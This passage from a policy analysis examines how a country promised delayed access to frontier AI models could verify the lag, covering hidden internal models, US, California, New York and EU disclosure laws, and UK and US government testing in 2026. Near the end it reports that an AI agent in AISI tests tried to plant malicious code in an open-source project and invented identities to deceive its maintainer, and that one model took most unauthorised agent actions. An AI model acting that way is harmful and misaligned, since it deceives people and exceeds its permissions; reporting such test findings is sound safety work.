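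If the promised lag runs from internal deployment, it starts with the model's first real work, and a provider could say that a model still in "testing" has done none. That would be hard to accept for a model whose findings led both companies to bring forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years. An access agreement should probably count any result that the company acts on as work. The recipient might also ask for the ability that produced the findings, but neither company wants to share it. Both are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

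Announcements cannot be converted into index points. A company chooses which successes to publish and need not mention its failures, so one spectacular result is weak evidence of average ability. A recipient could give its own model the same task, but once the answer is public, later models may have learned it in training. If announcements also started the countdown to promised access, the provider would have a reason to stop making them, and the public would lose useful information, including warnings about security flaws.

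### Release rhythm and computing commitments

A long gap between releases from a company that usually releases often might mean that it is holding something back. According to the dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days apart. Because these gaps vary so much, a recipient would have to wait well over three months before a gap looked unusual, and by then a 90-day deadline could have passed. A long gap might also have an innocent cause, such as a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

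Regular releases don't rule out a hidden lead either. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after that. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview for most of the second interval, which was about as long as the first. A company can regularly release public models from one line of development while it uses a better line internally.

Companies that file reports with financial regulators may have to disclose large commitments to buy computing power. These commitments are hard to fake, and a recipient can learn from them years ahead that a company expects to train or run much bigger models. But the company can also use computing power bought for training to serve customers, and a multi-year total in dollars does not show when it finished a particular model.

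Even the computing power used to train a single model is a poor guide to its ability. Epoch speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation as training GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores 147.43 to GPT-5's 150.00. A sudden rise in spending or an unusual silence could justify asking the provider questions, but neither would be good grounds for accusing it of a breach.

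### Tying the promise to public releases

A recipient could avoid most of this guesswork by accepting a promise tied to public releases, such as access within 30 days of general release. It would know on day 31 if the provider was late, and it could prove this to other governments. The provider would not have to reveal any secrets. But the provider could release its models late, or never, without breaking the promise.

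Governments can delay access too. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that the White House blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and limited computing power. On 5 May 2026, Singapore's Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government had no direct access to the model, and added, "do not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model".

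That was 70 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. If Singapore had held a 90-day promise counted from internal use, its access would have been due 20 days later. A promise counted from general release would have given it no claim, because there had been no general release.

Such a promise would still stop a provider from selling to everyone else while keeping one country waiting, and it would give that country a clear complaint if a later export rule cut it off. This protection against discrimination may be enough for a country that only wants to buy the same AI as its neighbours. But it is little to get in exchange for giving up frontier development, since a country that gave up nothing could buy the same public models.

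The parties could allow for a hidden lead in advance. If they want the recipient to stay within six months of the internal frontier, and assume that the hidden lead will not exceed 3.5 months (about the time from first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5), they can require access within 2.5 months of release. Compliance is easy to check, but the recipient bears the risk that the assumption is wrong. If the provider kept a model to itself for ten months, as OpenAI reportedly did with o1, the real lag could reach 12.5 months without the provider breaching the agreement.

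A better version of the promise might use the best public model from any company as the standard. The provider then couldn't lower the standard by holding back its own model, as long as a rival kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, while Mythos Preview was still restricted. According to ORF Middle East, GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in British government tests. Under a 30-day promise of this kind, Anthropic would have had to give a recipient a model as good as GPT-5.5 by 23 May, more than two weeks before it released Fable 5.

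This depends on competition between providers. A provider that had fallen behind could say that it had no model as good as its rival's, and checking that would again require inspecting its internal models. If one government held back all its companies, the standard would fall to the best foreign model, which might well be an open-weight model that the recipient could download anyway.

The agreement could also require a minimum rate of improvement, for instance 6 index points every six months, which is about the recent pace of public models. A recipient could check this roughly with its own tests, and a provider that stopped releasing models would soon be in breach. But the required rate would have to keep up with progress inside the company. If AI research sped up and the internal frontier rose by 3 points a month, the provider could meet the 6-point requirement while the recipient fell another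 12 points behind every six months.

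## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

Legislators can require companies to report facts that outsiders cannot discover on their own. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that partly concern the internal use of AI models. These laws are meant to prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse, not to help foreign customers. A recipient could still use the filings if they showed that a model exists, what it can do and when its use began.

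### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its duties concerning internal use apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that keeps all its models to itself may have too little revenue to meet the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, which had released nothing by mid-2026, could be exempt for that reason, although a recipient would most want to know about providers like it.

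Each covered company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Because these requirements cover only procedures, a recipient could learn how a company decides that a model is safe enough for its staff to use, but not whether the staff have recently received a new one.

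The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. SB 53 does not require the summary to name a model, give its test scores or say when staff began using it. The office must restrict the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from public records requests.

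SB 53 lets state officials pass some reports to the federal government, but the clause lists only reports of safety incidents and reports from employees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* appears to read the clause as also covering the summaries. If the narrower reading is right, the US government could promise a lag on behalf of its companies but have no clear way under SB 53 to get the summaries those companies had sent to California.

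The legislature considered making this information public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an August 2025 draft of the bill with a provision on "Internal use assessment publication". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed the duty to publish and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

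Even a recipient that could read the summaries might get them too late. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the company filed on the last day of each calendar quarter, its 31 March summary could have covered the model on day 35, well before a 90-day deadline. But if staff had started on 1 April, the next summary would have come on 30 June, the day of a 90-day deadline and 60 days after a 30-day one.

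SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the company deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. The report must include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The report need not say when internal use began, and a model used only inside the company needs no report.

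Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation or development does not count as deployment either. Some "early access customers" had Mythos Preview by 26 March, about two weeks before Anthropic published its system card. Whether Anthropic had to publish the card before giving them the model depends on whether they were using it or mainly evaluating it. A recipient of the access promise could not tell which from outside.

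A company that reported a false start date might not violate SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the company's own framework. A date that is a month late would often be irrelevant to both. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, which is small compared with the benefit of keeping a much better model to oneself for a few extra months.

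A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. A recipient has no right to see that information. This minor provision could still help in a dispute if a later agreement gave a court or a verifier access to such records, because the company could not easily claim to have discarded them.

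### New York's RAISE Act and the federal government

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, while complaining that it was not specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the law into line with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

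The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same published framework, confidential summaries and report at release as SB 53. A recipient would therefore learn little more from it about any particular model, but four differences could matter.

A company that wants to file less often than every three months needs the agreement of the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. That office may also share the summaries with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The law does not define the phrase, so a foreign government might argue that it qualifies. A state financial regulator seems very unlikely to send an American company's secrets abroad, but it could send them to the federal government.

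Large developers must also register every two years. The register will show which companies the law covers, who owns them and whom to contact, but it will not list their models.

The most useful difference is the office's power to make rules. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require a dated list of internal models without a new law, although it would need a safety reason. One such reason is that a regulator that doesn't know which models a company is using cannot judge whether the company has assessed them.

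New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A provider could avoid having to report a sensitive model to New York by keeping it away from its staff there.

Enforcement has barely begun. New York's law is not yet in force but will carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In California, the filings are confidential, so outsiders would probably not learn of a missing summary unless the Attorney General sued.

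The federal government may also override the state laws. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order does not repeal a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the United States were the provider, it might use such contracts to guarantee access, and any secrecy terms in them could prevent disclosure even to California's regulators.

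### What companies must tell the European Commission

The EU's AI Act can require a developer to report a model before anyone uses it. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it.

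This could reveal a model's existence while it is still in training, but it would not show when staff began using the model. Any information about capability might also be unreliable, because a company may argue in its notification that the model falls short of the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. A provider that wanted to withhold the model from a recipient would also claim that it falls short. Another answer in the FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company with no plans to release a model in Europe might conclude that it need not notify.

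The European Commission gets more detail through its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life. Under Measure 7.1, signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that covers the model's past and planned uses, including any part it plays in developing other models. An honest description would probably mention months of internal use, but the measure's wording on use does not require signatories to say when that use began.

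Measure 7.3 adds an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This might alert a careful official to the existence of a stronger model than the one in the report. But as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, Model Reports are due when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

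Article 91 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, with access through an API or to source code, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In principle, it could use these powers to obtain both a start date and a set of test results, which is more than California or New York can currently require by law.

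However, the AI Office has to know what to ask for. A leak such as Fortune's report on Mythos would give it a reason to send a request, but it would have no such reason if the model stayed secret. The Act must also cover the model in question, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally.

The EU both buys and regulates American models, so it might want guaranteed access for itself. Its AI Office could then hold information about a hidden model that the EU's own negotiators would want. If the office shared that information to claim access, American companies would have a strong reason to tell it as little as the law allowed, and safety supervision would suffer. They might also delay European releases. Recipients elsewhere, such as Japan or Brazil, would have no comparable office to give them such information.

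### Whether EU law covers purely internal models

The dispute arises because the AI Act treats systems and models differently. A model becomes part of a system when a company connects it to an interface, tools and permissions. The Act applies to companies that place systems on the market or put them "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market.

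*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) presents arguments for and against the view that the Act covers models used inside the company that developed them. The argument against relies partly on Recital 97, a passage in the Act's introduction that helps courts interpret it. According to the recital, the duties for models apply once the models are on the market. A company's own model is exempt if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

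The same recital also supports the opposite view. Under it, a model should count as on the market if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely work with a model on its own. A coding agent, for example, is a system because it needs access to files and the ability to run programs. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for coverage.

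The Commission's guidelines take a middle position. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A secret model that engineers use to maintain a company's commercial chatbot probably counts. If they use it only to design the chatbot's successor, the company could argue that today's product doesn't depend on it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

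A provider could also say that its model is for research, since Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because another recital treats "product-oriented" research separately. To tell the two apart, Pistillo borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals, which distinguish small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or improve its manufacture. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that helps build the next commercial model.

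Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service or on the market. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when internal deployment begins. A provider would therefore have a strong incentive to say that its staff were still testing the system, in order to keep the exemption.

Coverage of internal models would matter a lot to a recipient that could see the filings. The Code requires a Model Report when a model goes on the market. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the report should be due when staff start using that system, and its date would be a good estimate of the start date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* accepts this reading of Recital 97, which is hard to reconcile with its assumption that internal models need no Model Report.

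Pistillo's reading seems better for an agent that employees in Dublin use to work on a commercial product. It helps much less if the company restricts the agent to staff in San Francisco, because the Act refers to use in the Union. Another provision covers systems abroad whose output people use in the EU, so sending the agent's research results to Dublin might bring the agent back under the Act. A provider that wanted to hide a model could avoid this by excluding its European staff from the project, at least while the project was small.

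### Gaps that the laws share

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. One is uncertainty about what the laws cover. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, for example, so a company can decide for itself when experiments have become real work, and therefore when a promised lag begins.

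Another gap is that the laws rely on assessments made at particular times, while internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to require a report. A promise defined by capability would cover the March version too, but the January assessment would be the only record of what the system could do.

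The last gap is that regulators depend on companies for basic facts. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is deeper access than either state has, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so a company could use one internally for years without triggering the ban.

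By contrast, nuclear and drug regulators know that a reactor or drug exists long before the public uses it. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans to regulators before testing begins.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that companies should answer about their internal models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where they differ markedly, for instance in hacking. It would give scores on a few public benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which tests AI research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. It would also say what share of its internal computing goes to its internal models.

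Companies would report the scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A recipient of such a report would know that a model existed and have some idea of how good it was. It could run the same benchmarks on its own model, although Charnock and colleagues warn that these tests are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon reach the top of the scale.

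They considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than questions about its tasks, its autonomy and how the company monitors it. This makes sense for safety, since a dangerous model is about as dangerous in its second week as in its tenth. But the start date is essential for a promised lag. Adding it would take one line per model, and a company that had to inventory its internal models to answer the other questions would probably have the dates.

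The reporting standard by Delaney and colleagues is closer to what a recipient needs. It uses a decision tree to set reporting deadlines. A system is in scope if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If an in-scope system invalidates the developer's last "safety case", the argument that internal use is acceptably safe, a new report is due within 14 days. Otherwise, the developer files at least every three months.

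Because the standard compares internal models with released ones, it would usually require a report soon after a hidden lead begins, when the internal frontier moves ahead of the public one. The suggested evidence includes general test scores such as Epoch AI's index, so a report could also show roughly how large the lead was. The table below applies the standard to Mythos Preview, along with the other filings.

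| Filing | Due date for a model first used on 24 February 2026 | Day of internal use | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' benchmark scores | At the update, with no fixed number of days | From 0 | Regulators or trusted third parties, with a public summary |
| Delaney and colleagues' new safety case | 10 March | 14 | Regulators, with a public summary |
| SB 53 summary, if filed at the end of the quarter | 31 March | 35 | California officials |
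| SB 53 release report, if the April partners were the first users | 7 April | 42 | Public |

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has gone further and proposed that companies prepare a system card before they use a model internally. The card would then be dated before the start date, and a recipient who could read it would have the whole promised lag as warning. But the most informative tests come late. Most results in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview came from the last snapshot, while the check before internal use took 24 hours. A company would have to keep the model from its staff for weeks or write a much shorter card. A short card with a date and a few scores would be enough for a promised lag.

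Reporting when a model changes is better for this purpose than reporting on a fixed schedule. According to Pistillo, METR estimated that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If a company files every three months and starts using new models at random times, about a third of models with a two-month lead will be public before the next filing is due. However, reporting each change lets the company decide which changes are significant. Quarterly filing is a useful addition because a regulator can at least notice when a report is missing.

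### What disclosure costs the provider

Companies have good reasons to keep internal models secret. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from details of a model's origins. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, which would speed up a race that safety rules are partly meant to slow. Descriptions of safeguards can also help attackers get around them.

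News of a much stronger model might also attract thieves. Delaney and colleagues think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and perhaps harder. But thieves can already pay to use a public model, so they have more to gain by stealing one that nobody outside the company can use. The news could also leak from a foreign ministry that receives it.

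A promised lag requires a company to reveal less than a full safety report does. The recipient needs to know which model the company is using internally, when it started using it and how it compares with the model the recipient already has. The recipient doesn't need to know how the company trained the model, what it costs to run or how the company's monitoring works. The company would still reveal that the model exists and is good, which can be very valuable to a competitor for a few months.

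Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could tell regulators about a model first and the public after a short delay. This is compatible with a promised lag if the delay is shorter than the lag. If the lag is three months and the provider declares a model one month after first use, the recipient has two months to ask questions and prepare. An honest provider has to reveal the model at three months anyway, because it must then supply something equally good, so declaring it early shortens the period of secrecy by only two months. A provider that intends to cheat loses much more, so objecting to a short delay might be evidence of that intention.

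Summaries also protect trade secrets, but they can leave out what a recipient needs. A statement that internal models "remain within acceptable risk levels" would satisfy many safety officials, but a recipient could not use it to work out when access is due. Rounding would lose less information. A provider could give the week in which use began instead of the day, and a range of test scores instead of exact results. With a 90-day lag, a week's uncertainty about the start date is tolerable, and the parties could agree to count from the first day of that week.

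Existing laws rely on confidential filing more than any other remedy. It works well when the regulator needs the information, but here the recipient of the promised access needs it. If California's officials learned from a company's summary that it had been using a far better model for four months, they would have no duty to tell a foreign government and probably no right to. They would also have no reason to see anything wrong, because SB 53 doesn't prohibit keeping a model internal.

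A regulator could in principle answer a narrower question, such as whether a company has spent more than 90 days using a model clearly better than the one it supplies to the recipient. A yes or no would reveal little to rivals or thieves. None of these laws gives a recipient the right to such an answer, and the American summaries need not include the facts a regulator would need to give one.

Linking safety filings to access could also make the filings worse. Charnock and colleagues worry that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. The effect would be stronger if each entry also started a countdown to providing access to a model. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company could delay the countdown by delaying the assessment. A separate declaration of models and dates, with its own penalties for false entries,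 would give companies less reason to compromise their safety reports.

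## Britain's AI Security Institute and American control over early access

A government can also learn about unreleased models by testing them, if the companies agree. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested American companies' models until September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked the companies to hold their new models back. Unlike a recipient of promised access, Britain had no guarantee, had given up nothing in return, and received the models to look for dangers rather than to use them. But its access still depended on an American company and the American government, as a recipient's would.

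### What the institute could see

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science and technology ministry. It works with some developers under memoranda of understanding, and its access depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only new legislation could change that.

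That goodwill gave the institute extensive access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations it never released, and internal security information. In May 2026 the institute tested a newer snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, which was still restricted to selected organisations. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A month earlier, the first version had completed only the first attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a recipient would need results like these to show that the provider's most capable internal model had improved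 between two snapshots.

The institute's access had two weaknesses as a way to check a promised lag. First, the institute saw models before their release, which could be after internal use had begun. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic gave the institute Mythos Preview in April, and by 1 April Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 36 days, so a 30-day deadline would already have passed. Second, a company had no obvious reason to submit a model for pre-release testing if it didn't plan to release it.

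### The request and its reversal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access. According to the Financial Times, this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*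 (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it may have been longer. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, the instruction came before the launch on 1 September, and the interruption lasted at least 40 days. An American official also told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". However, Anthropic may have acted on its own in August and received the instruction later.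 The start date is therefore uncertain by several weeks, despite wide press coverage.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model these reports name as withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the September news as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but both refusals may concern the same model. The institute could still have bought access to Fable 5.1, which went on general sale the same day and has the same underlying model. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows, areas a security institute would most want to test.

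### What a missing model tells a tester

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1. It might have been following the government's wishes or making its own commercial or political choice. Safety is another plausible reason. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in the institute's tests that summer, and Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cybersecurity evaluations. Ticong notes that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 while it was restricted to American organisations, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the change.

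The institute at least knew it was missing a model, because Anthropic had announced it. Had the model been unannounced, the institute would have had to guess from the lack of a delivery whether it existed. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a company has a much better new model in any given month, and that it normally sends nine in ten such models to the institute. If none arrives that month, the chance that a new model exists falls to about 5%. But if the government has told the company to send nothing, the lack of a delivery is no evidence, and the chance stays at one in three. If the institute doesn't know about the instruction, it will still put the chance at about 5%.

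A recipient that relies on a testing body to warn it of hidden models is worse off when that body loses access, especially if the body isn't told. Britain could complain in September because a launch and a series of leaks had made its exclusion public, and it regained access within weeks. If Anthropic had used Mythos 5.1 only internally, the institute would not have known to complain.

### How the United States gained control in 2026

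The American government has its own testing body, CAISI, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. These continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". Companies often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, staff from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

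The US government therefore knows about some models that other governments do not. It is hard to say how many, because "unreleased" need not mean secret. Mythos Preview, for example, was still unavailable to the general public on 5 May. The agreements are also voluntary, so a company could show CAISI its next product without disclosing a research model.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a formal process for giving the government early access to some AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, companies can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days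 before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says an earlier draft reportedly had 90 days, which the administration cut after lobbying.

Even a 30-day government preview would use up much of a short promised lag. If a company promised a recipient access within 30 days and the government took its full preview, the recipient could get the model on time only if the company gave it to the government on the first day of internal use. If the promise was 90 days and the company kept the model to itself for 42 days, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a full preview would end on day 72, leaving 18 days to arrange the recipient's access. Because the threshold is classified, a recipient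 waiting on day 60 could not tell whether the model was in a government preview or the company was stalling.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI attributes the directive to general national security concerns and a dispute over a possible jailbreak of the models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including the EU, which Chatham House says had been offered Mythos only days earlier after weeks of negotiation.

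The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House already knew what OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, could do when it asked the company to restrict the release. OpenAI complied without a directive. On 26 June, it limited the model to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, and it did not name them. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to the Associated Press story in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In the same story, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials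 were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

### Where the trusted-partner scheme stands

At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in mid-June, diplomats discussed with Lutnick whether allies could get a standing exemption. One diplomat told Rose and colleagues that the partners exempted might be countries or companies. The sources expected no statement, and RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The export controls ended two weeks later, which removed the immediate reason for an exemption.

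The United States has a programme for choosing early customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 1 August, officials had finished the framework for reviewing models before release, but they did not publish it. They showed it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it. The review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it excludes Chinese open-weight models.

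In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the trusted-partner programme as confusing, and membership of it as perhaps one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America. There appears to be no public rule on how a foreign country could qualify or how long it would have to wait.

Foreign bodies get access case by case. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". A recipient promised access at a fixed lag would want a specific date instead.

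### The security case for going first

The administration said it made the September request to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Project Glasswing has a similar rationale, that defenders who get a model first can repair the worst flaws before attackers learn of them. The June order sets up a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for flaws and distribute the repairs. The order is also meant to get defensive tools to places such as rural hospitals and community banks, which could not find the flaws themselves.

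Each additional organisation with access is another place a model or its findings could leak from. Testers pose an unusual risk because they often work with the safeguards off. In one of the institute's summer tests, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. No official has publicly linked this incident to the September request, but it would be a reasonable ground for checking a tester's precautions before giving that tester a stronger model.

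There are good objections too. British and American banks use much of the same software, so Americans often need to repair the flaws that British testers find. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, excluding it slows the work that the head start is meant to allow. Chatham House argues more broadly that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. The June directive has a weaker justification than the September request. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the directive had a factual basis.

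The security case seems strong enough to justify a head start of a few weeks. A recipient could accept one if the agreement fixed its length and counted it as part of the promised lag. The September request reportedly had no fixed end and applied until American agencies finished their tests.

The case for withholding information about a model is also much weaker than the case for withholding the model itself. During the American review, the companies could have told the institute that a new model existed, when staff had begun using it and roughly how it compared with the last one. Such a notice would not help an attacker break into anything, though thieves who saw it would learn that there was something worth stealing. Even before the review ended, a recipient could use the notice to work out when its access was due.

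### Why the company's home state has to be a party

If a company had promised a recipient access to Fable 5, the June directive would have forced it to choose between breaking its promise and breaking American law. It would presumably have obeyed the law and argued that the order excused the delay. RUSI mentions the strongest commitment a company has offered in this position, which is Microsoft's promise to European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. Such a promise has some value, but a lawsuit can easily last longer than a promised lag of three months.

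The recipient therefore also needs a promise from the company's home state. The June order does not provide one, because under its last section it creates no right enforceable against the United States. An agreement would have to limit the length of any government preview and say when, if ever, export controls could interrupt the recipient's access. It should also say how the recipient would be compensated for an interruption, perhaps with earlier access to the next model.

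Having the state as a party makes secrecy somewhat less of a problem. A government that has tested an unreleased model can't later say it didn't know about the model, and it could tell the recipient when the lag began. But the same government can order the company to withhold the model and ask its own testers to say nothing. A recipient dealing only with a company might hope that the company's government would expose a false declaration, but not if that government wants the model kept secret.

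Other disputes could affect access. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". The October reversal counts against that prediction, at least for now.

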